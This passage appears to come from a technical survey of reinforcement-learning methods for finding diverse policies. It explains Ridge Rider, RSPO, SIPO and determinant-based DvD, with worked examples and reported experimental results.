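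A more basic problem is that a falling loss does not guarantee that the solutions differ. Another reviewer tried ridge riding on random cubic functions of two variables and found that the paths sometimes separated and sometimes came together, but could not prove a general result either way. The meta-review of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper listed the lack of mathematical insight into diversity as a main weakness, so the case for Ridge Rider depends on its experiments.

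### An approximate version for neural networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too many to compute at every step. The approximate version only uses products of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without building the whole table:

H v = ∇( (∇L) · v )

Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. To find a ridge, GetRidges can use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a matrix and rescales the result. The part of the vector along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value grows fastest, so the vector gradually turns in that direction.

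After each step along the ridge, UpdateRidge corrects the old eigenvector by gradient descent on a separate loss:

| (1/λ) H e/|e| − e/|e| |²

This loss is zero exactly when e is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The old values are a good starting guess because the Hessian has changed only slightly. A second theorem in the paper guarantees that the correction converges exponentially fast under similar conditions, and faster when the eigenvalues are well separated.

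Parker-Holder and colleagues tested this version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Following ridges, their network reached about 98 per cent accuracy. When they kept the original eigenvector fixed, no run got beyond 90 per cent, even after a large search over settings. Following random directions that improved the loss never gave more than 30 per cent. The network also learned the digits in a different order on different ridges, with 0 and 1 early on the sharpest ridges and 8 on much gentler ones. The researchers also tried a modified version on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading cue. These tests show that a neural network can learn by ridge riding, but they involve labelled images and no policies.

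### Finding rewards in a tree

The main reinforcement learning test used the small random trees on which gradient descent had shown a bias towards easy solutions. At each node the agent goes left or right, and at the end of a path it receives either −1 or 10. A solution is a policy that reaches a reward of 10. The policy was tabular, and the experimenters calculated the expected return exactly from the whole tree instead of sampling episodes.

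The trees had depths of 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ridge Rider searched breadth-first and kept the six ridges with the most negative eigenvalues at each branching point. It ended a ride if the policy stopped improving or if the overlap between successive eigenvectors fell below 0.95. When a step would have broken the overlap limit, the algorithm halved the step and tried again. All the methods had the same number of steps.

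Ridge Rider often found over 90 per cent of the solutions, while gradient descent found at most 50 per cent at any depth. Following random directions from the saddle also did badly, so it is not enough to start at the saddle and move in different directions.

A further test on trees of depth 12 compared the full algorithm with a version that computed the eigenvectors at each branching point but did not update them during a ride. The fixed-eigenvector version was competitive with the full algorithm, and both did better than random directions chosen to improve the return. Most of the benefit in these trees therefore seems to come from picking good initial directions. A plausible explanation is that a tabular policy becomes almost deterministic once its parameters have moved far enough in any direction, so the initial eigenvector may already determine a path to a reward.

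In the digit experiments, by contrast, updating the eigenvector was essential, so the trees are a poor guide to how much updating matters in a neural network. The meta-reviewer asked for a comparison with random orthogonal descent directions. The published comparison doesn't require the directions to be orthogonal, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so it probably answers most of that request.

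Parker-Holder and colleagues also ran a version that estimated the loss and its Hessian from 100 sampled episodes at a time. On 10 trees at each depth, it found clearly more solutions than an ordinary policy gradient method at depths 4 and 6, with some gains on larger trees. They describe these results as only indicative because the problem is so small.

### Coordinating on a lever

The fingerprint has a different use in zero-shot coordination, which researchers test with cross-play. If runs a and b each produce policies for both players, the cross-play score is

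J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵇ)

which is the expected return when player 1 uses its policy from run a and player 2 uses its policy from run b. Self-play is the case where both policies come from the same run.

Parker-Holder and colleagues used a game with ten levers. Each player picks one lever without communicating. If they pick the same lever they both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. If each run settles at random on a lever from one group, the expected scores are:

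| Group of levers | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that pay 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Two that pay 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One that pays 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary self-play training favours the levers that give a reward of 1, which are the worst choice when playing with a stranger. The lever that gives 0.6 is the best choice because it is the only one with that reward.

Ridge Rider can find this out without a description of the symmetries, because symmetric solutions share an eigenvalue. Suppose levers 1, 2 and 3 pay the same, and an eigenvector e makes both players favour lever 1 over lever 3. Swapping levers 1 and 2 changes neither the loss nor the starting point, because the policy there treats the two levers alike. The swapped direction, which favours lever 2 over lever 3, must therefore have the same curvature as e, and so the same eigenvalue.

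Eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue can't be ranked by it. Any linear combination of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue, so the solver returns an arbitrary set. Two runs can therefore both follow "ridge number 5" and end at different levers. A direction with a unique eigenvalue, however, has the same rank in every run.

The sharpest ridge in this game happens to lead to the 0.6 lever. At an exact saddle, neither player can gain by favouring any lever, so each must pull every lever with a probability inversely proportional to its payoff. These probabilities are 0.149 for the 0.6 lever, 0.112 for each 0.8 lever and 0.090 for each of the others. With the usual softmax policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exponentials of its parameters, the return curves upwards most sharply in a direction that mainly favours the lever the players already pull most, here the 0.6 lever.

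The players agree in advance on which fingerprints to try. Each player then runs the algorithm independently many times, computes the average cross-play score for each fingerprint, and plays the one with the highest score. In tests with 25 runs, repeated five times, the top-ranked ridge consistently gave the 0.6 lever and the highest cross-play score. The players need to use the same procedure, so the method offers no guarantee with a partner who trained some other way.

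Repeated eigenvalues also reduce the search, because the algorithm only needs to explore one direction for each distinct eigenvalue. If a task has n parameters, including N > 2 interchangeable groups of m parameters each, the Hessian at an invariant point has at most n − m(N − 2) distinct eigenvalues. The lever game has 20 parameters, ten for each player. Its seven equal levers give N = 7 and m = 2, so there are at most 10 distinct eigenvalues.

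Ridge Rider can't separate equally good policies when the loss has no curvature between them. In the invented level with an upper and a lower route, an agent that already crosses equally well by both gets the same return whichever it picks. The loss is flat in that direction, so the eigenvalue is zero and there is no ridge to follow. The routes can form a ridge only while the agent is still learning to cross, when taking the upper route more often and getting better at it raise the return together.

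### An extension to games with several losses

The lever game has one loss because the players share their reward. When each player has a separate loss, one can stack the players' gradients into one vector and compute its table of derivatives, the *game Hessian*. This table is generally not symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex. Suppose one player controls x and minimises xy, while the other controls y and minimises −xy. The stacked gradient is (y, −x), and the eigenvalues are i and −i. The parameters circle the origin instead of moving away along a line, so Ridge Rider has no ridge to follow.

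In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2022) extend the method by looking for *bifurcations*, which they define as points where a small change in the initial parameters leads training to a very different result. With a single loss, saddles are the only relevant bifurcations. Games can have others that are far from any point with zero gradient, so shrinking the gradient will not find them.

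Lorraine and colleagues find them with a measure based on the *Lyapunov exponent*, which describes how quickly nearby paths separate:

exponent(d) = average over k training steps of log |Jₜd|²

Here d is a small displacement, rescaled to length 1, and Jₜ is the matrix by which training step t multiplies small displacements. For ordinary gradient steps, Jₜ is I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H is now the game Hessian. For one step from a saddle with a single loss and a small step size, the exponent is largest along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, so the method picks the same direction as Ridge Rider. In the two-variable example with α = 0.1, one step multiplies a displacement along x by 1.4 and one along y by 1.1, giving exponents of 0.67 and 0.19.

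Generalized Ridge Rider adjusts the starting parameters to maximise the largest exponent. It then branches both ways along the directions in which nearby training runs separate fastest, and trains each branch with an ordinary optimiser. Lorraine and colleagues tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each policy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round. A player's loss is about 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both always defect.

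| Search method | Lowest loss found | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted start, branching, gradient steps | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| One random start, branching, gradient steps | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 20 random starts, gradient steps | 1.997 | 1.998 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 | 1.396 |

LOLA is a training method that accounts for how the other player will learn. Of the methods in the table, only branching from an adjusted start found both cooperation and full defection. Branching from a random start led every copy to the same solution, so the outcome depends on the starting point as well as the directions. The comparison covers only two broad outcomes in a ten-parameter game whose returns the researchers could calculate exactly.

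In his thesis, *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, Lorraine (2023) lists several remaining problems. The method has no guarantees if training is noisy or doesn't settle. The number of steps k needs tuning, because a short horizon can miss a bifurcation and a long one makes the exponent hard to optimise. He also found the method hard to scale to larger systems.

### Obstacles in deep reinforcement learning

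Noise is the main obstacle to using Ridge Rider on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. The tree and lever results used exact returns, but an agent normally has to estimate its return from episodes, and estimates of second derivatives vary even more than estimates of the gradient. Pacchiano and colleagues concede in their list of likely questions that the method needs many samples for this reason.

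*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) measured curvature while training two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 12 simulated control tasks. It used a million state-action pairs to estimate the Hessian's eigenvectors precisely for PPO. A few directions had much larger curvature than the rest and changed fairly slowly during training, which is encouraging for ridge riding. But almost all the other eigenvalues were packed close to zero, which makes it difficult to tell gentle ridges apart or follow one reliably. This matters because the gentle ridges are the ones that gradient descent misses. The gradient mostly lay within the few sharp directions.

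Ridge Rider also requires a lot of computation. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that finding every eigenvector of a Hessian takes about n³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters. Hessian-vector products avoid this, but the search still needs many of them for every branch. Lorraine and colleagues reduced the number by applying the power method to I − αH, whose largest eigenvalue corresponds to H's most negative eigenvalue when α is small. With 100,000 products, their digit classifier reached 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for the original method. With a million products, the accuracies were 93 and 91 per cent.

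Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledged that harder problems would need better ways to handle noise, to compute eigenvectors with non-extreme eigenvalues and to follow eigenvectors robustly. No one seems to have published a use of Ridge Rider to find different policies in deep reinforcement learning since then. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) uses a related calculation, Hessian-vector products, to adjust the gradient in SAC. It reduces computation by measuring curvature only within a small set of recent gradient directions and reusing the result for several updates. The method achieved higher average returns than SAC on six simulated control tasks with the same amount of experience, but it trains a single policy and does not branch. Measuring curvature only in recent gradient directions would also suit Ridge Rider poorly, because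 they are unlikely to include the directions that gradient descent neglects.

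## Finding policies one at a time under a novelty constraint

Ridge Rider never checks how its policies behave. A more common approach is to train one policy in the ordinary way, store it, and then train another that has to behave differently. For the k-th policy the problem is

maximise J(πₖ), subject to D(πₖ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ

where J is the expected return, D is a behavioural distance and δ is the threshold. The first policy faces no constraint, and each later policy faces one more than the policy before it. Nobody has to decide in advance how many policies to look for. The difficult part is enforcing the constraint without spoiling the training.

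### Bonuses and early endings

The simplest method is to pay the agent for being different. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* adds α times the squared MMD between the new policy's trajectories and those of the most similar earlier policy to the return. It found both ways round a pit in a navigation task where restarts of ordinary training found only one. It also produced four treatment policies from the records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Their estimated value was about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians' own decisions, and they favoured different drug doses. (These are estimates from past records, and no patient received the treatments.)

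The weight α of a bonus is hard to choose. Suppose the old strategy earns 10 and has a diversity of 0, a real alternative earns 6 and has a diversity of 3, and aimless wandering earns nothing but has a diversity of 5. With α = 1, the old strategy has the highest total. With α = 2, the alternative does, and with α = 4, wandering does. A constraint needs no weight, and any threshold above 0 and up to 3 selects the alternative. But a threshold between 3 and 5 selects wandering, so the threshold still needs tuning.

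A constant diversity bonus also interferes with learning. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2020) points out that an untrained policy is already very different from a good one. Almost anything useful it learns makes it more like the earlier policies, so the bonus discourages learning from the start. A constraint has an effect only when the new policy gets too close to an old one.

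Their main method, Interior Policy Differentiation, enforces the constraint by ending episodes early. At each step, the algorithm updates a running average of the difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the most similar earlier policy. If the average falls below the threshold after a short start-up period, the episode stops and the agent loses any later reward. The default threshold is the average difference between ordinary runs with different seeds.

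Sun and colleagues trained ten policies with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and then ten more that each had to differ from every earlier one. The average return rose from 1,292 to 2,536 for a one-legged hopping robot and from 1,127 to 1,875 for a running one, but only from 2,196 to 2,282 for a walking one. The hopping robots trained with PPO tended to leap as far as possible and then fall, and the constraint kept later policies from repeating this. Performance dropped when the threshold for how much policies had to differ was too high.

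Ending an episode works as a penalty only if the agent would have earned more by continuing. In a task that charges a small cost for every step, an agent could benefit from copying an old policy so that the episode ends early. Zhou and colleagues object to ending episodes because the agent learns nothing from a stopped episode about how to become more different from the old policies.

### Filtering trajectories in RSPO

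Reward-switching policy optimization (RSPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, tests each complete trajectory instead of stopping it partway. The test asks how likely the old policy would have been to choose the same actions. The answer is the *negative log-likelihood* of the trajectory:

NLL(τ; πⱼ) = −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ)

A high score means that πⱼ would rarely have acted this way. The average score over the new policy's trajectories is the cross-entropy that Zhou and colleagues use as their behavioural distance. Each earlier policy has an indicator φⱼ(τ), which is 1 if the score reaches the threshold δⱼ and 0 if it does not. The algorithm accepts a trajectory only if it passes the test for every earlier policy, so the overall indicator φ(τ) is the product of all the φⱼ(τ). The *filtering objective* counts reward only on accepted trajectories:

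J_filter = E[ φ(τ) Σₜ γᵗrₜ ]

Suppose that in the invented level with a coin at its right-hand end, the old policy takes the upper route with probability 0.9 and the lower with probability 0.1, and takes all other actions on both routes with probability 1. An upper trajectory scores −log 0.9, or 0.105, and a lower one scores −log 0.1, or 2.30, so a threshold of 1 accepts only the lower route. If the new policy takes the lower route with probability p, it earns 1 on those episodes and nothing on the others. Its filtered return is therefore p, and training pushes p towards 1.

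A constraint on the average score would be weaker. The average is 2.30p + 0.105(1 − p), which reaches 1 at p = 0.41, so a policy that took the upper route in 59 per cent of episodes would satisfy the constraint. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, maximising the filtered return is equivalent to requiring every trajectory the new policy can produce to pass the test.

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. A rejected trajectory counts as zero, so if every accepted trajectory had a negative return, repeating the old strategy would score higher than finding a new one. The proof also assumes that the task has several globally optimal policies that differ by at least the threshold. Most of the experiments look for local optima with different returns, which the proof doesn't cover.

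### Switching to a different reward

Filtering throws away data. If nearly every trajectory fails the test, nearly every episode earns zero and the agent has little to learn from. RSPO therefore replaces the task reward on rejected trajectories with an *intrinsic reward*, one that the algorithm generates itself:

J_switch = E[ φ(τ) Σₜ γᵗrₜ + λ Σⱼ (1 − φⱼ(τ)) NLL(τ; πⱼ) ]

On each trajectory, the agent receives either the task reward or the intrinsic reward, but not both. Once the new policy stops producing rejected trajectories, training continues on the task reward alone.

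In this formula, the intrinsic reward for each action is −log πⱼ(a|s). Zhou and colleagues call it *behaviour-driven* because it rewards actions that the old policy would rarely take. Its main benefit is that it rewards partial progress towards the novelty threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and each unusual action adds 2.30 to the score. The filter gives no reward to a trajectory with one or two unusual actions, but the intrinsic reward is larger for two than for one, which leads the agent towards the three it needs to pass the threshold.

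The weight λ has to be small enough that failing the test never gives more reward than passing it. In the example with two routes, an upper trajectory fails and receives a reward of 0.105λ, while a lower one passes and receives 1, so failing would give more reward if λ were above about 9.5.

The second kind of intrinsic reward is *reward-driven*. After training each policy, the algorithm fits a network f to predict the task reward at every step of that policy's trajectories. It then pays the new policy the squared error of the prediction:

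r = ( f(sₜ, aₜ) − rₜ )²

The error is usually large in states that the old policy rarely visited and where the reward differs from the network's prediction. This leads the agent to new sources of reward, which unusual actions alone may not do. It would probably help little in the invented level, where neither route gives any reward until the agent touches the coin.

RSPO sets each threshold automatically, at α times the average score of a random policy. With two routes, that average is 1.20, and any α between about 0.09 and 1.9 separates the routes. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with α = 1 and watching the share of accepted trajectories. This share should fall early in training, as the new policy drifts towards an old strategy, and then rise quickly to 1. If it never falls, α is probably too low.

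When there are many earlier policies, different trajectories fail different tests, so the size of the intrinsic reward fluctuates. For searches of ten or more policies, Zhou and colleagues smooth the reward by replacing each φⱼ with its average over a batch. If 70 per cent of trajectories pass the test for one policy, every trajectory receives 30 per cent of the intrinsic reward associated with that policy.

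### Results where the strategies are known

In 4-Goals, an agent starts in the middle of a square and earns a reward for touching any of four landmarks. The landmarks have fixed positions in the easy version and random positions in the other two. In the hard version they also differ in size, and the smallest, which is an eighth as wide as the largest, gives 30 per cent more reward. Each landmark is one strategy, so researchers can count the strategies exactly.

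RSPO found all four strategies within four iterations in every version, even with the intrinsic reward switched off. Diversity-inducing policy gradient found all four in four out of five runs of the easy version, but did no better than random restarts in the other two versions. Only RSPO learned to reach the smallest landmark in the hard version. A variant that used the same cross-entropy as a constant bonus reached no landmark smaller than the second-largest, so much of the improvement came from the filter.

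Monster-Hunt is a stag hunt on a 5 × 5 grid with two agents, two apples and a monster that moves towards the nearest agent. Two agents who meet the monster together gain 5 each, but an agent who meets it alone loses 2. Apples are safe but give a smaller reward. Zhou and colleagues sorted the strategies into four types: eating apples, waiting for the monster together in a corner, waiting together at an edge, and chasing it together. Chasing it together gives the highest reward.

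RSPO found all four types in 20 iterations. Random restarts, diversity-inducing policy gradient and a standard exploration method found only apple-eating. Reward-randomized policy gradient, which trains on altered versions of the reward, missed the edge strategy. The full method was also the only version of RSPO that learned to chase:

- Without switching, the agent received both kinds of reward all the time and did not learn to chase.
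- Without any intrinsic reward, the share of accepted trajectories stayed low throughout training, so the agent never got away from apple-eating.
- With only the behaviour-driven reward, the agent still missed the chase. The many places to wait give almost the same return, and the reward-driven bonus helped the search to skip past them.

The count of four types is partly a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues identified the types from maps of where the agents met, and someone who counted each corner separately would get a higher total.

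Escalation, the game with the moving light, also allows an exact count of equilibria. Each player gains 1 whenever both step onto the light together. If only one steps onto it after L joint steps, that player loses 0.9L, so cooperating becomes riskier the longer it lasts. RSPO learned to cooperate for the whole game in its second iteration, and it found an average of 7.7 equilibria across three runs of ten iterations each. Reward-randomized policy gradient was the only other method in the comparison to find any cooperative equilibrium.

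### StarCraft strategies counted by eye

Zhou and colleagues also trained RSPO on two battles from StarCraft II. In the easy one, two marines fight a single Zealot, which can attack only at close range. In the hard one, two colossi, which can walk up cliffs, fight 64 Zerg units. Each method produced four policies, and the researchers counted how many looked different:

| Method | Two marines against one Zealot | Two colossi against 64 Zerg units |
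|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 2 | 2 |
| Diversity-inducing policy gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Joint training with a cross-entropy bonus | 3 | 2 |
| TrajeDi | 1 | 3 |
| RSPO | 4 | 4 |

After two more iterations, RSPO had found six strategies in the hard battle. In one, the colossi stand on a cliff and shoot while the enemies wander below. In another, one colossus blocks a mountain pass and draws the enemy's fire while the other shoots from a distance. The policies had a median win rate of 98.4 per cent.

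Zhou and colleagues made these counts by watching recordings and using their own judgement, because they knew of no accepted measure of diversity for such complex games. They expected each strategy to be visibly different and easy for a person to describe. Two of the six strategies are mirror images, in which the colossi stay together and clear the enemy from the left or from the right. The counts also vary between comparisons, with random restarts finding two strategies in the hard battle in the main results but only one in a supplementary test. A gap of one strategy between two methods is therefore weak evidence, although RSPO had the highest count in both battles.

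### Adjustable weights and state distance in SIPO

Fu and colleagues keep the one-at-a-time search in SIPO but change both the distance and the way of enforcing the constraint. SIPO uses state distance, in either its Gaussian-kernel or its Wasserstein version. It enforces the constraint with *Lagrange multipliers*, which are weights that the algorithm adjusts during training:

minimise over π, maximise over λⱼ ≥ 0: −J(π) − Σⱼ λⱼ ( D(π, πⱼ) − δ )

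Each earlier policy πⱼ has its own weight λⱼ, which starts at zero. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The policy takes a step to increase the return plus the weighted distances. SIPO splits each distance into a small intrinsic reward for every state visited, so an ordinary policy gradient method can optimise it.
2. Each weight changes by η(δ − D), where η is a step size. It rises while the new policy is too close to πⱼ and falls once the policy is far enough away. The algorithm keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum.

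For example, with δ = 3, D = 1 and η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2 per update. If the distance then grows to 5, the weight falls by 0.2 per update until it reaches zero. After that, training continues on the task reward alone, whereas a fixed bonus would keep pushing the policies apart.

Fu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a near-stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring almost no improvement, if the return and distance vary smoothly with the policy. For returns between 0 and 1, however, the proof allows the distance to fall short of the threshold δ by as much as 1 divided by the maximum weight. That weight was 10 in the experiments, so the shortfall could be 0.1, which is larger than the Wasserstein thresholds in football (0.012 or lower). The proof is therefore not much help in practice, and the case for SIPO depends on its experiments.

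The football tests used three scenarios: three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, a counter-attack, and a corner kick. To count strategies, Fu and colleagues recorded which teammate was nearest the ball throughout a winning episode, removed the moments when the ball was between players, and deleted consecutive repeats. Two policies counted as the same if they produced the same sequence of players. A program can apply this rule, but people chose to compare policies by their passing routes. The table gives averages over three runs.

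| Scenario and number of policies | SIPO, kernel | SIPO, Wasserstein | Diversity-inducing policy gradient | RSPO | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers, 4 policies | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack, 4 policies | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Corner, 4 policies | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Three attackers, 10 policies | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | no result |

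With four policies and three runs, a difference such as 3.0 against 2.7 means little. The results for ten policies are more convincing. In every run of the first scenario, SIPO with the Wasserstein distance also found the "one-two", in which a player passes to a teammate and runs past the defender for the return pass. None of the other methods found it.

Seeking variety sometimes lowered performance. In the corner scenario, SIPO's policies won 56 per cent of games on average with the Wasserstein distance and 72 per cent with the kernel, compared with 71 per cent for ordinary training. RSPO's policies won only 23 per cent. The pattern was similar for a simulated humanoid, where the average return was 5,299 for ordinary training, 3,763 for SIPO with the Wasserstein distance and 1,455 for RSPO.

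Fu and colleagues then changed one part of the Wasserstein version at a time. In the three-attacker scenario, the average number of strategies found fell from 3.0 to 2.7 with RSPO's action-based distance, 1.3 with a filter like RSPO's and 1.0 with a fixed weight, so how the constraint was enforced mattered more than the choice of distance. The distance made more difference in the corner scenario, which has eleven players on each team. There, the action-based distance reduced the number of strategies found from 3.0 to 1.7.

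The comparison may be unfair to RSPO. Fu and colleagues reused its settings from the hard StarCraft battle instead of tuning them for football. They also gave the filter the same threshold as the adjustable weights, although a filter requires every trajectory to reach it and the weights require only the average to. The results show that RSPO doesn't transfer easily to football, but a better-tuned filter might have done well.

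If the state includes many irrelevant features, using state distance may lead SIPO to find policies that differ only in those features. Fu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing which features to compare, such as the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball.

### Policies held in place by the constraint

A policy that satisfies the constraint can still be a poor example of a distinct strategy. Zhou and colleagues warn that the best allowed policy may lie on the boundary, where D = δ. Such a policy is not a local optimum of the task, because a small change back towards the old policy would raise its return if the constraint allowed it.

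Suppose the old policy always takes the upper route and earns 1, while the lower route earns 0.98. The Wasserstein distance between the two routes is 4.9, so a policy that takes the lower route with probability p is 4.9p away from the old one. With a threshold of 3, the best allowed policy has p = 0.61. The lower route earns 0.02 less, so this policy takes it only as often as the constraint requires. The search therefore finds a mixture that still takes the upper route 39 per cent of the time, instead of a separate second strategy.

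RSPO's filter prevents this mixture, because every upper trajectory would fail the test and earn no task reward. But the filter can still produce a policy that only just passes. In the earlier hopping example, the threshold was 18.5. Replacing an ordinary step with a hop adds 4.6 to the score, so an agent can follow the old route, hop four times and pass with 18.7. If hopping were slightly slower than walking, the best policy on that route would hop exactly four times.

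Zhou and colleagues say that a well-chosen threshold often avoids the problem. One could also check for it by removing the constraint and continuing to train each new policy. A policy at a true local optimum should stay roughly where it is, while one held in place by the constraint should drift back towards the old strategy.

### Why the order matters

Each policy in the sequence depends on the ones before it, and the first is usually the one ordinary training finds most easily. Ruling out that policy can help when it is poor, and in Escalation it led straight to the best one. When the first policy is already good, later ones tend to be worse. Over five iterations of RSPO, the average return fell from 2,343 to 1,194 for a simulated running robot, but only from 3,146 to 2,707 for a humanoid.

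The first policy can also use up more than one strategy. If it takes the upper and lower routes equally often, a trajectory on either route scores 0.69. A threshold above 0.69 rejects both routes and a lower one accepts both, so the filter can't accept only one of them. With the higher threshold, the second policy would have to differ in some other way, such as by hopping.

Choosing policies one at a time can therefore give a worse set than choosing them together. But Fu and colleagues prove that if the distance measure D is a metric, a sequential search with half the novelty threshold earns at least as much total return as the best set chosen jointly with the full threshold. This assumes each step finds the best allowed policy, and it doesn't apply to RSPO because the cross-entropy it uses is not a metric.

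An iteration can also fail outright. Zhou and colleagues report that the problem becomes harder as the list of earlier policies grows, and that some iterations break a constraint or return to a strategy already found. These failures make it hard to know when to stop, because an iteration that finds nothing new may mean either that no strategies are left or that training failed to reach one. They don't lower the count of distinct strategies.

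## Training a whole population to differ

RSPO and SIPO freeze each policy before they train the next, so they can't improve an earlier policy using what they discover later. Joint training updates all the policies together, so they adapt to each other. This requires a score for the variety of the whole population. The average distance between pairs of policies, the obvious choice, can be high even when some of the policies are copies of each other.

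### A determinant that detects copies

Diversity via determinants (DvD), the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, starts from the kernel similarity between two policies' action vectors, which lies between 0 and 1. For M policies, these similarities fill an M × M table, the *kernel matrix* K, which has ones along its diagonal because every policy is identical to itself. DvD uses the determinant of K as the diversity of the population. With two policies of similarity k, the matrix has rows (1, k) and (k, 1), so

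det(K) = 1 − k²

The determinant is 0 for two identical policies and 1 for two with no similarity at all. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75.

One can picture each policy as an arrow of length 1, with the similarity of two policies equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The arrows form the edges of a slanted box (a parallelepiped), and the determinant of the similarity matrix is the square of the box's volume. If two arrows point in almost the same direction, the box is nearly flat, even if the other arrows are spread widely.

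Parker-Holder and colleagues illustrate this with a small task that has five optimal policies. The vector for each policy has two entries, and the five vectors are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and its centre, (0, 0). Suppose a population of five replaces the centre with a second copy of one corner:

| Population | Sum of pairwise distances | Determinant (with length scale l = 1) |
|---|---|---|
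| Four corners and the centre | 19.3 | 0.54 |
| Four corners, one of them twice | 20.5 | 0 |

The distances between the four corners add up to 13.7 in both cases. The centre is 1.41 from each corner, which adds 5.7. The duplicate is 0, 2, 2 and 2.83 from the corners, which adds 6.8. A search that maximised total distance would therefore select the duplicate over a distinct policy. With the duplicate, the determinant falls to zero because two rows of the matrix are equal.

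Parker-Holder and colleagues also argue that the determinant is close to zero whenever the vectors nearly fit into a space of fewer dimensions, because some policies are then combinations of others. This is true for a linear kernel, which multiplies the vectors directly, but not for the Gaussian kernel that DvD normally uses. With the Gaussian kernel, the five policies in the example have a determinant of 0.54, even though they all lie in a plane.

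### The objective and its guarantee

DvD maximises the returns of all M policies plus a weighted diversity term:

J(π₁) + … + J(π_M) + λ det(K)

Theorem 3.3 of the paper gives conditions under which the best population consists of M different optimal policies:

- The task has a finite number of states and actions, and the policies are tabular.
- At least M distinct policies are optimal, and all earn the same return R.
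- Every other policy earns less than R − Δ, for some Δ above zero.
- The weight λ is above zero and below Δ.

The proof uses the eigenvalues of K, which are never negative and add up to M. Their product, the determinant, therefore lies between 0 and 1, so diversity can add at most λ to the objective. Including a suboptimal policy lowers the total reward by more than Δ, which is greater than λ, so the best population contains only optimal policies. Among such populations, the determinant is above zero only if all the policies are distinct.

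The third condition excludes most policies that choose actions at random. A policy that takes a bad action once in a million steps falls only slightly short of R, so no fixed gap Δ can separate it from the optimal ones. The theorem also treats policies as distinct if their actions differ at all, so M ways of hopping along one route would satisfy it. The theorem describes the best possible population, which training may not reach.

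### Choosing the weight during training

A designer rarely knows Δ, so DvD switches between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 during training. It chooses between them with Thompson sampling, an algorithm for *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which a gambler must find which of several slot machines pays best. For each setting, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for how often that setting leads to a higher return. In each round it draws a number from each distribution, uses the setting with the larger number, and records a success if the return then improves. If λ = 0.5 has succeeded in 6 rounds out of 8 and λ = 0 in 2 out of 8, the distributions have averages of 0.7 and 0.3, so the algorithm will probably choose λ = 0.5 in the next round.

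Because success means a higher return, this rule treats diversity as a way to explore. It doesn't reward keeping two equally good policies apart. Jiang, Piao and colleagues (2024), in *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the algorithm assumes a constant chance of success, when that chance changes as the agents learn. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe this as a simplifying assumption. Phasic Diversity Optimization has no weight to choose. One phase trains policies for return alone and stores the good ones. A separate phase copies the best M, so diversity training can't damage the stored originals. It uses the determinant to push the copies apart and stores a copy only if it performs well enough.

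Another difficulty is that the determinant becomes tiny when all the policies are alike. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the determinant is 0.19 for two policies but only 0.0005 for five, so small changes barely affect it. Parker-Holder and colleagues derive the gradient of its logarithm, which doesn't shrink in this way. But the logarithm is undefined when two policies are exact copies, which is common in methods that replace weak agents with copies of strong ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a smoothed matrix:

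K̃ = βK + (1 − β)I

where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, two identical policies have a determinant of 0.02 instead of 0. This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't push the copies apart, because a Gaussian kernel is flat at zero distance. Something else, such as different training episodes, has to separate them slightly first.

### Better exploration or more solutions?

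Parker-Holder and colleagues built two versions of DvD. DvD-ES uses an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to a policy's parameters and moves them towards the noise that scored best. It perturbs all the policies at once and gives each one credit for the determinant of the whole perturbed population. DvD-TD3 builds on TD3, a gradient method that learns from a store of past experience. The policies in DvD-TD3 share this store and a network that estimates future returns.

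Most of the experiments report the return of the best agent in the population, so they measure exploration. In one, a point agent has to reach a goal behind a wall, and its reward is minus its distance from the goal. Moving straight towards the goal gives a return of about −800, because the agent gets stuck at the wall. Going round the wall gives more than −600 but looks worse at first. DvD-ES with five agents solved the task in all 10 runs. Neither a plain evolution strategy nor NSR-ES, which rewards each agent for its average distance from the others, got past the wall.

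The Humanoid test also measures exploration. The simulated robot earns 5 for every step it stays upright, so it can collect 5,000 by standing still. After a million steps of experience, the median return of the best agent over seven runs was:

| Method | Median best return |
|---|---|
| DvD-TD3, five agents | 6,091 |
| TD3, five agents without the diversity term | 5,654 |
| TD3, one agent | 5,727 |

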